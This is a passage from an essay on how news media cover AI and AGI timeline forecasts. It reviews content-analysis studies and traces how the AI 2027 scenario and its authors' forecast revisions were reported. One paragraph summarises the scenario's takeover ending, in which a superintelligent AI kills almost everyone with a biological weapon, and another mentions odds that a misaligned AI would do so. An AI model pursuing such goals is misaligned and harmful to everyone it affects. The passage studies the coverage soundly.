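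The British team also read the articles closely. In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen argue that reporters, through the sources they chose and the comparisons they offered, built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies able to solve nearly any problem. Readers could therefore come to expect something like AGI without having read a forecast of it.

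In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) tested whether three leading American newspapers hyped AI. They analysed 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022: 100 from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated, and their coding agreed closely when the researchers compared it. The researchers counted a period as hype only if newspapers both used extravagant language and paid AI more attention than before.

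By that standard there was no hype. Coverage had fallen since 2019 but was still well above its level in the early 2010s. Few articles used extravagant language, and usually only in a sentence or two connected with people developing the product. Disappointment was more common, as in a Times article on the abandoned ambitions for IBM's Watson system. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and only five articles in total were entirely about the future. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" rarely appeared, mostly in criticism of unrealistic visions.

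Vicsek and colleagues call this coverage cautious. That fairly describes the language, but benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. That lead comes entirely from the Journal, where benefits dominated in 58% of articles and costs in 27%. In the other two newspapers combined, costs dominated in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%.

The people in a story mattered at least as much as the newspaper:

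| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product under discussion | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| Anyone working for a company at the time | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| Experts outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 31% | 56% |
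| Government officials or politicians | 35 | 14% | 63% |

The first three rows add up to the whole sample, while the others overlap. "Invested" includes university researchers describing systems they were building. When an article cited only invested people but was still negative, the journalist had usually supplied the criticism. This happened in 38% of the Times articles that cited only invested people and 7% of those in the Journal.

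These figures do not show that sources determine a story's tone, because reporters choose sources to suit the story. They call the company when covering a product launch and look for people who have left it when investigating a scandal. One of the former employees in the sample was Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired as co-lead of its ethical AI team. She was criticising a company's conduct rather than forecasting when AI will match people, so the row for former employees provides little evidence of how newspapers treat former insiders who make forecasts.

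### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after that sample ended. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage in the six months before the launch with coverage in the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, the Daily Mail, Fox News and the Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

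Software then labelled the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, using a database of "frames". A frame here is a type of situation with roles, such as a warning, which has a speaker and a topic. This is much narrower than Entman's sense of the word. The researchers picked out the frames connected with danger, including deception, weapons and crime. At least one of these appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after it, and the frame for warnings became three times as frequent.

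A story about AI catching fraudsters could also receive a danger label, so two people read 400 of the labelled sentences, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. This is stronger evidence of growing alarm than the seven-point rise in labelled articles. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuse, such as fraud, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled.

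In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used software that scores the words in a text to analyse 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Over the seven years, the emotional tone became slightly more negative, but language about the future became more positive. Paluch also compared the months before and after three OpenAI releases, and found that tone became significantly more negative after GPT-3, an earlier language model, but not after ChatGPT. The sample contained only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it may have missed many stories that mentioned only "ChatGPT".

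North American journalists may also write negatively about most subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI in *The Many Morals of AI*. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that appeared in the same searches but were not mainly about AI. They used two language models to write a one-sentence moral for each article and judge its tone.

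An estimated 33.1% of the North American articles about AI were negative, more than twice the share in any other region, but the estimate for the North American comparison articles was higher still, at 40.8%. Morals about caution were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage than in AI coverage elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers accounted for tone. A negative story about AI is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper regards AI as unusually dangerous.

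João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, an attitude Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability". They describe the coverage as a "mediated technological drama" in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, and journalists take part as well as narrate. They offer this description as an alternative to classing coverage as either hype or criticism. All three newspapers repeatedly compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. The summary gives no sample size or percentages, so it is hard to tell how typical these stories were.

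Ranieri judged the Brazilian press more harshly in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, which analysed 104 articles from Folha and its rival O Globo and found them superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. The two accounts of Folha may be compatible, since a newspaper can report a power struggle over AI without examining anyone's claims about the technology.

### Which dangers make the news

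Counts of the risks that journalists write about give little support to the complaint about killer robots. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 31,252 freely available articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 12,385 articles that reported negative impacts of AI, summarised those impacts and sorted them into seven categories from a list of AI risks compiled at MIT. On 300 impacts that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

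Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 37.3% of the American articles in this sample, and in the other countries the share ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa. Deliberate misuse of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, was nearly as common, and it was the leading category in several countries. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 15.5% of Indian articles and 25.9% of Israeli ones. Over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency was the least common category, at 9.3% overall. The mix of categories also varied with the politics of American outlets.

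These figures do not measure how often journalists mentioned extinction, because the AI safety category covers both systems that break easily and systems with dangerous abilities. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a separate category for existential risks and found them in 6.7% of its North American coverage and 9.0% of its European coverage. It found societal risks in 50.9% of the North American coverage. The pattern was similar in Sweden, where *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that most articles had no central argument about risk and only 11 had one about long-term risk. One of these 11 accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and described ChatGPT as a small step away from AGI.

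Counts like these weight every article equally. A few prominent stories about extinction might stay with readers longer than dozens about biased software, but a content analysis can't measure that.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Vicsek and colleagues studied a lull in coverage after the 2019 peak and before the 2023 surge, when AI had recently disappointed people. Their result is good evidence against the claim that newspapers always hype AI, but it doesn't show how the same newspapers covered AI after ChatGPT's release.

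The choice of outlets also affects a study's findings. Even within one country and one year, the Journal and the Post gave opposite impressions of AI. Ryazanov and colleagues wanted to know what the general public reads, so they started from a list of the most visited news sites. They then dropped subscription sites because the articles were difficult to retrieve. As a result, their sample shares no outlets with that of Vicsek and colleagues.

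Researchers also count different things. Suppose an article praises a hospital's new AI for reading scans quickly but includes one sentence warning that criminals could misuse it. Vicsek's coders would record the article as dominated by benefits. Ryazanov's software would probably give it a danger label. Piper and Pearman's language models might give it the moral that innovation saves lives, and Allaham's would classify the warning as misuse. All four classifications would be correct, but a newspaper full of such articles would look enthusiastic in two of the studies and worried in the other two.

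Researchers disagree most deeply about what "hype" means. Vicsek and colleagues define it as very positive expectations combined with growing attention. They acknowledge that other scholars describe "doomsday hype", which combines extreme expectations of AI's abilities with a catastrophic ending, and they suggest that later research include it. The definition matters for timeline forecasts because a story that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 and kill everyone makes an enormous claim about technology. A coder measuring tone would still record the story as negative, and perhaps as evidence of caution by the press.

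Other scholars define hype so broadly that counting articles could hardly disprove its existence. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, treat it as more than exaggeration, because it organises attention and resources in and around journalism. Dodds and colleagues, in *AI hype in journalism*, want researchers to ask how hype works and set aside whether it is justified. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (2026) likewise aims to explain how African online news produces and sustains hype. These are reasonable questions, but they assume that hype exists, which Vicsek and colleagues were trying to test.

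On the narrower definition, the evidence supports a limited version of the charge. Stories that quote only a product's developers tend to be favourable, and they have made up a sizeable share of AI news. There is much less evidence that the press as a whole exaggerates what AI can do.

### Five frames for timeline forecasts

These studies coded AI coverage in general, and none separated timeline forecasts from other AI news. The five frames below are therefore the author's own list, compiled from headlines. They overlap, and the list doesn't show how common each one is.

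The simplest pattern is the countdown. In January 2026, Popular Mechanics published *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest*. The article reported on an analysis of 15 years of surveys and mentioned that some experts think the singularity will never happen, but the headline used only the earliest end of that range. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power had central estimates in the 2030s at about that time, well before the 2047 median of the 2023 survey. A countdown omits this spread and usually leaves the predicted event undefined.

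Two headlines about AI extinction risk gave the outcome but not the steps that would lead to it. The New York Times headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" gave neither a date nor a probability, and *New Scientist*'s "5% chance" headline gave a probability but no date. Most of the disagreement is about how capable AI would lead to human extinction, and many readers may fill in those steps from films. Horvathova's thesis at the London School of Economics examined British news articles that portray AI as an existential risk and how these portrayals intersect with science fiction.

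Other journalists treat forecasts as company marketing. The headline of Heaven (2025), *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, frames AGI as a belief held within the technology industry. Heaven argues that the concept is too vaguely defined to debunk and that its predicted dates keep shifting. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies.

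Its examples are less persuasive than its argument because the dates are different kinds of estimate. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a median estimate for AGI, with a 50% chance of it arriving by 2028. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean anything from about five years to more than ten. Dario Amodei of Anthropic named 2026 as an early possibility and added that AGI could take much longer. These statements are compatible, so they cannot show that anyone moved a date to please investors. Treating forecasts as marketing also leaves out forecasters who have no product to sell, and a company can profit from a forecast that turns out to be correct.

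Stories of retreat report that a forecaster has changed his mind. The clearest example is the Guardian's "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", from January 2026. The verb "delays" makes it sound as if the expert postponed an event rather than revised an estimate. The headline also leaves out how uncertain the earlier date was, so readers are likely to conclude that the forecaster was simply wrong.

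The last frame presents the debate as a quarrel between camps. Schubert's headline "The tables have turned on AI sceptics", which comes from commentary rather than a news story, implies that there are two sides and one is now winning. Researchers use similar groupings. A study cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, "effective accelerationism" (the view that faster technological progress is better), immediate harm to society, and a balance of risks. Dividing people into camps makes a complicated argument easier to follow, but it combines separate questions. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 may dread it or look forward to it, and so may someone who expects it in 2045. A headline about sceptics does not show whether they doubt the date, the danger or the whole idea. The frame also leaves out people who spread their probabilities over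 several decades and so belong to no camp.

### How newsrooms should cover AGI

Hashim argued in *The media reckons with AGI*, written for the journalism site Nieman Lab, that journalists were about to repeat their worst mistake on climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was warming the planet, yet for decades newspapers balanced the scientific consensus against its opponents. Hashim wrote that most journalists greeted AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff". He said that people inside AI companies were sincerely trying to build it and expected to succeed soon, and that some prominent independent scientists agreed with them. He wanted newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt, expand their AI coverage considerably, and investigate what a world with AGI could look like, including how police and armies might use it.

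Hashim discloses that he has an interest in one of these recommendations, as grants director at Tarbell, an organisation that funds AI reporting. The climate comparison is a bigger problem. Giving both sides equal space misled readers about climate change because scientists largely agreed. AI forecasters' central estimates are more than a decade apart, so a reporter who quotes people with very different timelines is describing the field accurately.

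Hashim's argument does not depend on a consensus. Newspapers report on hurricanes that may never reach land because the damage would be severe if they did, and even a modest chance of AGI within a few years would justify serious coverage for the same reason. He is also right that executives can believe what they say, though they may still be wrong. Before 2025, Hashim reported that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years, and whether they were right depends on the definition of AGI.

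The opposite worry is that journalists already take companies too seriously. Nielsen concludes that reporters often accept claims about what AI can do, or might later do, at face value. Dodds and colleagues note that earlier stories about automation relied on government officials, while stories about "AI" rely on technology executives. An opinion piece reposted as Briefly's *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI* predicts that an executive will announce AGI on stage, in front of benchmark scores, and that the news media will not be ready. It advises reporters to be wary of company vocabulary, arguing that "reasoning" models do not really reason but only break queries down and spend longer on them. That advice also needs some scepticism, since breaking a problem into parts and working through them is much of what people mean by reasoning.

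Magalhães goes further. He thinks journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. He and Hashim both object to companies making decisions for everyone else, but they disagree about whether the public most needs to prepare for powerful AI or to ask whether it has to come. A reporter can serve both purposes by including a forecast's conditions. Readers who see "probably in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows it down" learn that powerful AI may come soon and that people could slow it down.

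The two sides could also agree on some reporting habits. Dodds and colleagues recommend a wider range of expert sources, and figures from Vicsek and colleagues are consistent with that advice. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only invested people, but in 46% of those that also cited others. Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* recommends that journalists write "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" instead of plain "AI", which can make readers think of AGI when the story is about a chatbot. Even "AGI" is too vague for a timeline forecast, so the reporter has to say what the machine would be able to do.

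## How AI 2027 was reported, from April 2025 to November 2026

*AI 2027* is a good case for checking news reports against a forecast because its writers kept dated records of what they believed. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025, lengthened their timelines during the rest of that year and shortened them in 2026.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027. China steals the company's AI, and the two countries race while AI systems take over the research needed to improve them. An employee resigns and leaks a memo about warning signs to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few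 months and manages to make its AI safe.

The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. According to a history that the AI Futures Project compiled later, which defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained the difference in the scenario's first footnote, writing that their median was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts".

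Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts by decades before any newspaper reported a delay of a few years. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which the group translates into a median of roughly 2070. His median fell to about 2050 in early 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022, after he had joined OpenAI. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 at the start of 2024. The earliest figures are rough because the group had to infer a median from a single probability.

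### Spring 2025

The New York Times profiled the group in the week of the launch, and The Star in Malaysia ran the same article as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). When the columnist visited the group's office in Berkeley, Kokotajlo wrote four predicted milestones on a whiteboard: a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027, a superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027 or early 2028, and general superintelligence soon afterwards. He said the group predicted agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

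Those were the scenario's dates, and they were earlier than Kokotajlo's own median. The columnist wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in two to three years, which was close to Kokotajlo's view but several years earlier than Lifland's. The profile was otherwise fair and quite sceptical. It included Kokotajlo's condition that current trends had to hold, and a complaint from Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. The columnist also doubted that superhuman coders would automatically gain the other skills needed for general intelligence, and warned that a dramatic story could distract people from duller outcomes in which AI causes little trouble.

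Six weeks later the Times published columnist Ross Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) introduced the forecast by saying that "some kind of machine god" might be with us by 2027. Before describing the scenario, Kokotajlo said that the future was very hard to predict, that things could go faster or slower, and that he was currently guessing "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilisation. Listeners heard the 2028 guess within a few minutes, but it was missing from the headline.

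The next day the Times ran another article, headlined "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) shows the two headlines together. They conflict less than they appear to, because Lifland thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive in 2031 or later. He might have accepted the second headline, depending on what "anytime soon" meant.

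Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The psychologist Gary Marcus called some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Lifland said on the podcast AXRP that the scenario got more attention than he had expected, around the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. He was less happy with the response. The group had hoped critics would write detailed scenarios of their own, but he found few of high quality, and some readers focused on the exact year or were annoyed that it was not the writers' median forecast.

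### The stories of January 2026

On 30 December 2025 the group released a new computer model of AI progress, which gave later dates than its old one. In January several news organisations reported the change, mostly as news about the end of humanity. In their headlines, the Guardian described a "leading AI expert" as delaying it, and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". Inc. reported that an expert who had predicted it for 2027 was changing his timeline. The Independent's headline mentioned a "doom timeline" and an expert's warning that AI could be the "last technology humanity ever builds".

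The new model did not forecast the end of humanity, so it had no such forecast to delay. The Guardian acknowledged this in the body of its story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* acknowledged it too. The quotation in that headline came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who disagreed with the group's timeline, rather than from the forecasters. He was describing what could happen if nobody works out how to make AI safe.

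Inc. made the largest factual error. It began its story, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, humanity dies about three years after that date, and in only one of the two endings.

The writers had also thought less about the date of extinction, on which the newspapers had based their headlines, than about almost any other date in the scenario. When AXRP's host asked why a superintelligent AI would wait two years before killing people, Lifland said that the group did not feel strongly about the number and had not thought much about the exact timing. He put the chance that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) would kill everyone below 50%, and said that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

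Smaller outlets repeated the story. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie reported that humanity might be wiped out "by the mid-2030s", where the Guardian had written "by mid-2030". This was probably a copying error, since much of the rest of its account resembles the Guardian's.

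### What the forecasters had changed

The AI Futures Project replied within the month, objecting that the Guardian, Inc. and the Mirror had implied it was once confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. By early 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. When the scenario came out, its co-author Scott Alexander had suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

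The group also complained that newspapers had compared its old modal year with new figures of other kinds. The Washington Post, for example, set the old mode against Kokotajlo's new median. Like-for-like comparisons give much smaller delays:

| Figures compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | around 2028 or 2029 | one or two years |
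| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about two and a half years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about three and a half years |
| Scenario's date for superintelligence, then the date newspapers took from the new model | late 2027 | 2034 | about seven years |

The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had lengthened, and a shift of two and a half years in nine months is substantial. But most of that shift was already known by January. Kokotajlo's median had reached the end of 2029 in August 2025 and 2030 in November.

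That November he had posted on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, and that they were now a bit longer still. He gave his current forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The Guardian quoted the first part of the post, stopping just before the date. The Independent included the date but presented the post as an explanation of the December model, which had not yet been released.

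### Where 2034 came from

The Guardian and The Independent both gave 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence. That date probably came from the model's website. Visitors can enter their own estimates for the model's many inputs, such as how quickly AI is improving at long tasks, and the website calculates when each milestone arrives. At first it showed the result of a single run with every input set to Lifland's median estimate. Lifland said on AXRP that he was the model's first author, and that journalists attributed the results to Kokotajlo even though a note beside the graphs named Lifland. This attribution was the group's third complaint, and the group has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings.

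The other dates fit this explanation. According to the AI Futures Project, the new model with Lifland's median settings put a superhuman coder in December 2031, which matches the "early 2030s" that the Guardian gave for autonomous coding. The year 2034 also appears twice in the same post, as a rival model's date for AGI and as Kokotajlo's result for automated coding if he assumed a slower kind of growth, but neither is a date for superintelligence.

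News reports widely attributed a 2034 date for superintelligence to Kokotajlo, but it was neither his forecast nor Lifland's. Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later, so his own date was probably well before 2034. Lifland said on AXRP that his median for superintelligence was about 2036.

Lifland's forecast was later than the single run partly because he thought the model was probably missing something and moved his date for automated coding (AC) back by about a year and a half. The single run also used median inputs, which leave out the possibility of long delays. Reaching AC, or getting from AC to TED-AI, could take much longer than he expected, and a long delay in either step would make TED-AI late. This is why his medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, even though his median for the time between them was only about 1.25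 years.

The stories also gave readers a misleading idea of why the dates had moved. The Guardian quoted a risk expert, Malcolm Murray, who said that many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were, and a policy researcher who said that the world was more complicated than science fiction. That may describe other forecasters. But the AI Futures Project attributed its change mainly to correcting its own model. Using Lifland's median settings, it divided the five-year difference between the old and new dates for a superhuman coder roughly as follows:

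- Two years came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model ignored the fact that improvements become harder to find, and it also contained a bug.
- One year came from expecting slower growth in a leading company's computing power and staff.
- One year came from including the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which the old model had left out.
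- One year came from new estimates of other inputs. About 0.6 of a year of this reflected measured progress that was slower than the old settings had predicted.

On this accounting, disappointing AI progress explained only about an eighth of the shift. Outside critics had already found some of the faults in the old model. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, and he moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the model. These mistakes are a good reason to trust the group's models less, but they are little evidence that AI had stalled. Readers of the January stories might reasonably have concluded that it had, and Kokotajlo encouraged that conclusion by remarking on X that things were going more slowly than in the scenario.

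In the December post Kokotajlo also wrote that he planned to revisit his forecast within about three months and expected to shorten it somewhat, partly because of private information. (Strictly, a forecaster who expects to do this should shorten his forecast at once.) Readers who got that far would have known that his move to a longer forecast might be temporary.

### The authors' share of the blame

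Because the scenario was called *AI 2027*, most readers took 2027 as the prediction. Lifland told AXRP that the title contributed to a greater focus on timelines than the group had anticipated. The year 2027 was both Kokotajlo's median and his most likely year when Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. By publication it was no longer his median. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that the group kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland confirmed that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

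That is an understandable reason for a group of five not to revise a long document, but it meant that the project's most prominent number was earlier than the median of anyone who wrote it. They disclosed this in a footnote from the start, and Alexander's post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the main text introduced the scenario as the writers' "best guess", and many journalists on a deadline will not read footnotes. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the foreword saying that they did not know when AGI would be built and that their medians had been later than 2027. If that paragraph had been there in April, the mode would have been much harder to mistake for a median.

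Kokotajlo himself blurred the distinction when he told the Times that the group predicted agents better than humans at everything by about the end of 2027. He was more careful in his interview with Douthat. The group could reasonably complain that nobody had read the label on its website, but it had put one person's results on the front page of a project that the public associated with someone else.

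The writers wanted the attention that a vivid story brings. Lifland said that scenarios suit a wide audience because they feel more real than abstract arguments, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The writers added the more hopeful ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, but Inc. ignored the second ending.

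The group therefore deserves much of the blame for the belief that 2027 was its central forecast, and some for the confusion of modes with medians, since it admits that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode prominently. It is hard to blame the group for reports of an apocalypse in April 2027 or for the Mirror's claim to know "exactly how long is left", because neither the scenario nor the model supports them.

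### The February grades

By February 2026 the group could check its predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of progress on each measurable prediction with the speed in the scenario. They concluded that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was slightly faster than in a central run of the original model,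 but only two-thirds as fast as on the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

In the scenario, full coding automation arrives 21 months after publication and superintelligence after about 33. At 65% of that speed, they take about 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved their forecast to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they added a note that later data put the pace nearer 75%. Without the allowance for slower growth, that gives August 2027 and the end of 2028.

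Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, which gave them a reason to be generous. But they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet and chose one of their less flattering averages as the headline figure. If they had not first grouped similar predictions, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The exercise covered only nine months and mostly easier questions. A benchmark score in 2025 is weak evidence of whether AI research will accelerate as sharply as it does in the scenario's 2027.

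### Shorter forecasts

On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project published the shorter timelines that Kokotajlo had expected. The post, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

Much of the change came from new measurements by METR. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, and he now put it at every four. But some of the change was a matter of judgement. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. That saves about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months if the doubling time stays at four months, which could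 account for around a third of the change in his date.

In July the group published *AI 2040*, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Axios correctly reported it as a call to slow down. The year 2040 was a goal rather than a forecast, so a reader who knew only the two titles could have wrongly concluded that the group had moved its forecast back by 13 years.

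*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published on 16 August, moved the median for AC earlier again, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Halstead gave January 2029. These dates assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. The three had also regraded the scenario and now estimated that real events were moving at 70 to 90% of its pace.

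The new forecast relied less on METR's task lengths, because nobody knows how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. The authors' preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In its simplest version, the model assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the excess doubled every five months and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

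5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which ends in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of about 4, while a METR study measured at most 1.2, though METR thought its result too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 delays it to about May 2029. Even so, three methods based on uplift, revenue and task length gave fairly similar dates for AC, which made the authors somewhat more confident.

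One small news site, Auton AI News, had picked up none of this by 12 October. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, and he had since shortened it. The 2034 date was for superintelligence and was calculated with Lifland's settings. The article combined the main errors of the January coverage and added a new one by presenting the superintelligence date as a date for AGI. It is weak evidence about the press in general, but it shows that a mistaken number can circulate long after the forecaster has corrected it.

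Four weeks later the group published a post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

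This change was much larger than the one in August. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. The group looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion, so they turned to other methods. They used several simpler extrapolations, most of which put SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also restricted the old model to runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. They warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made errors. A careful report would have mentioned the model's failure alongside the new date, since a forecast that moves this far in three months could move again.

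### Coverage of the delay and of the reversal

The January update, which lengthened the forecast timelines, seems to have attracted more coverage than the April and August updates, which shortened them. The Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post, Inc. and the Daily Mirror all reported the January update, and smaller outlets followed. Comparable headlines about the April and August updates are hard to find.

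This comparison is only a rough impression based on a handful of known stories. Most of the January ones are easy to find because the AI Futures Project listed them in order to correct them. The group didn't have that reason to list accurate stories, or stories about its later updates. A proper comparison would search the same news database for the same number of weeks after each update and count every story that mentioned the new dates.

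If the imbalance is real, it could have causes other than hostility to the forecasters. In January a famous prediction seemed to be failing, which is an easy story to tell, whereas in April a group that had recently lengthened its forecast partly reversed the change. The August authors wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much". The longer forecast also came with a new model and website, while the April update was a short blog post.

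## Who counts as a former lab insider

Auton AI News and 凤凰网 both called Kokotajlo a former OpenAI researcher in headlines about his forecasts. The same description fits one man who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models until 2026, one whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, and one who left the year before it released ChatGPT. They knew different things and left for different reasons. Some of the best-known people to leave made no forecast.

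### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, according to Fortune (2023). He was a 75-year-old vice president and engineering fellow when he resigned in the spring of 2023. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reports that he wanted to voice personal concerns about AI's threat to society. Most headlines called him a "godfather of AI", a description based more on his university research since the 1980s than on anything he saw at Google.

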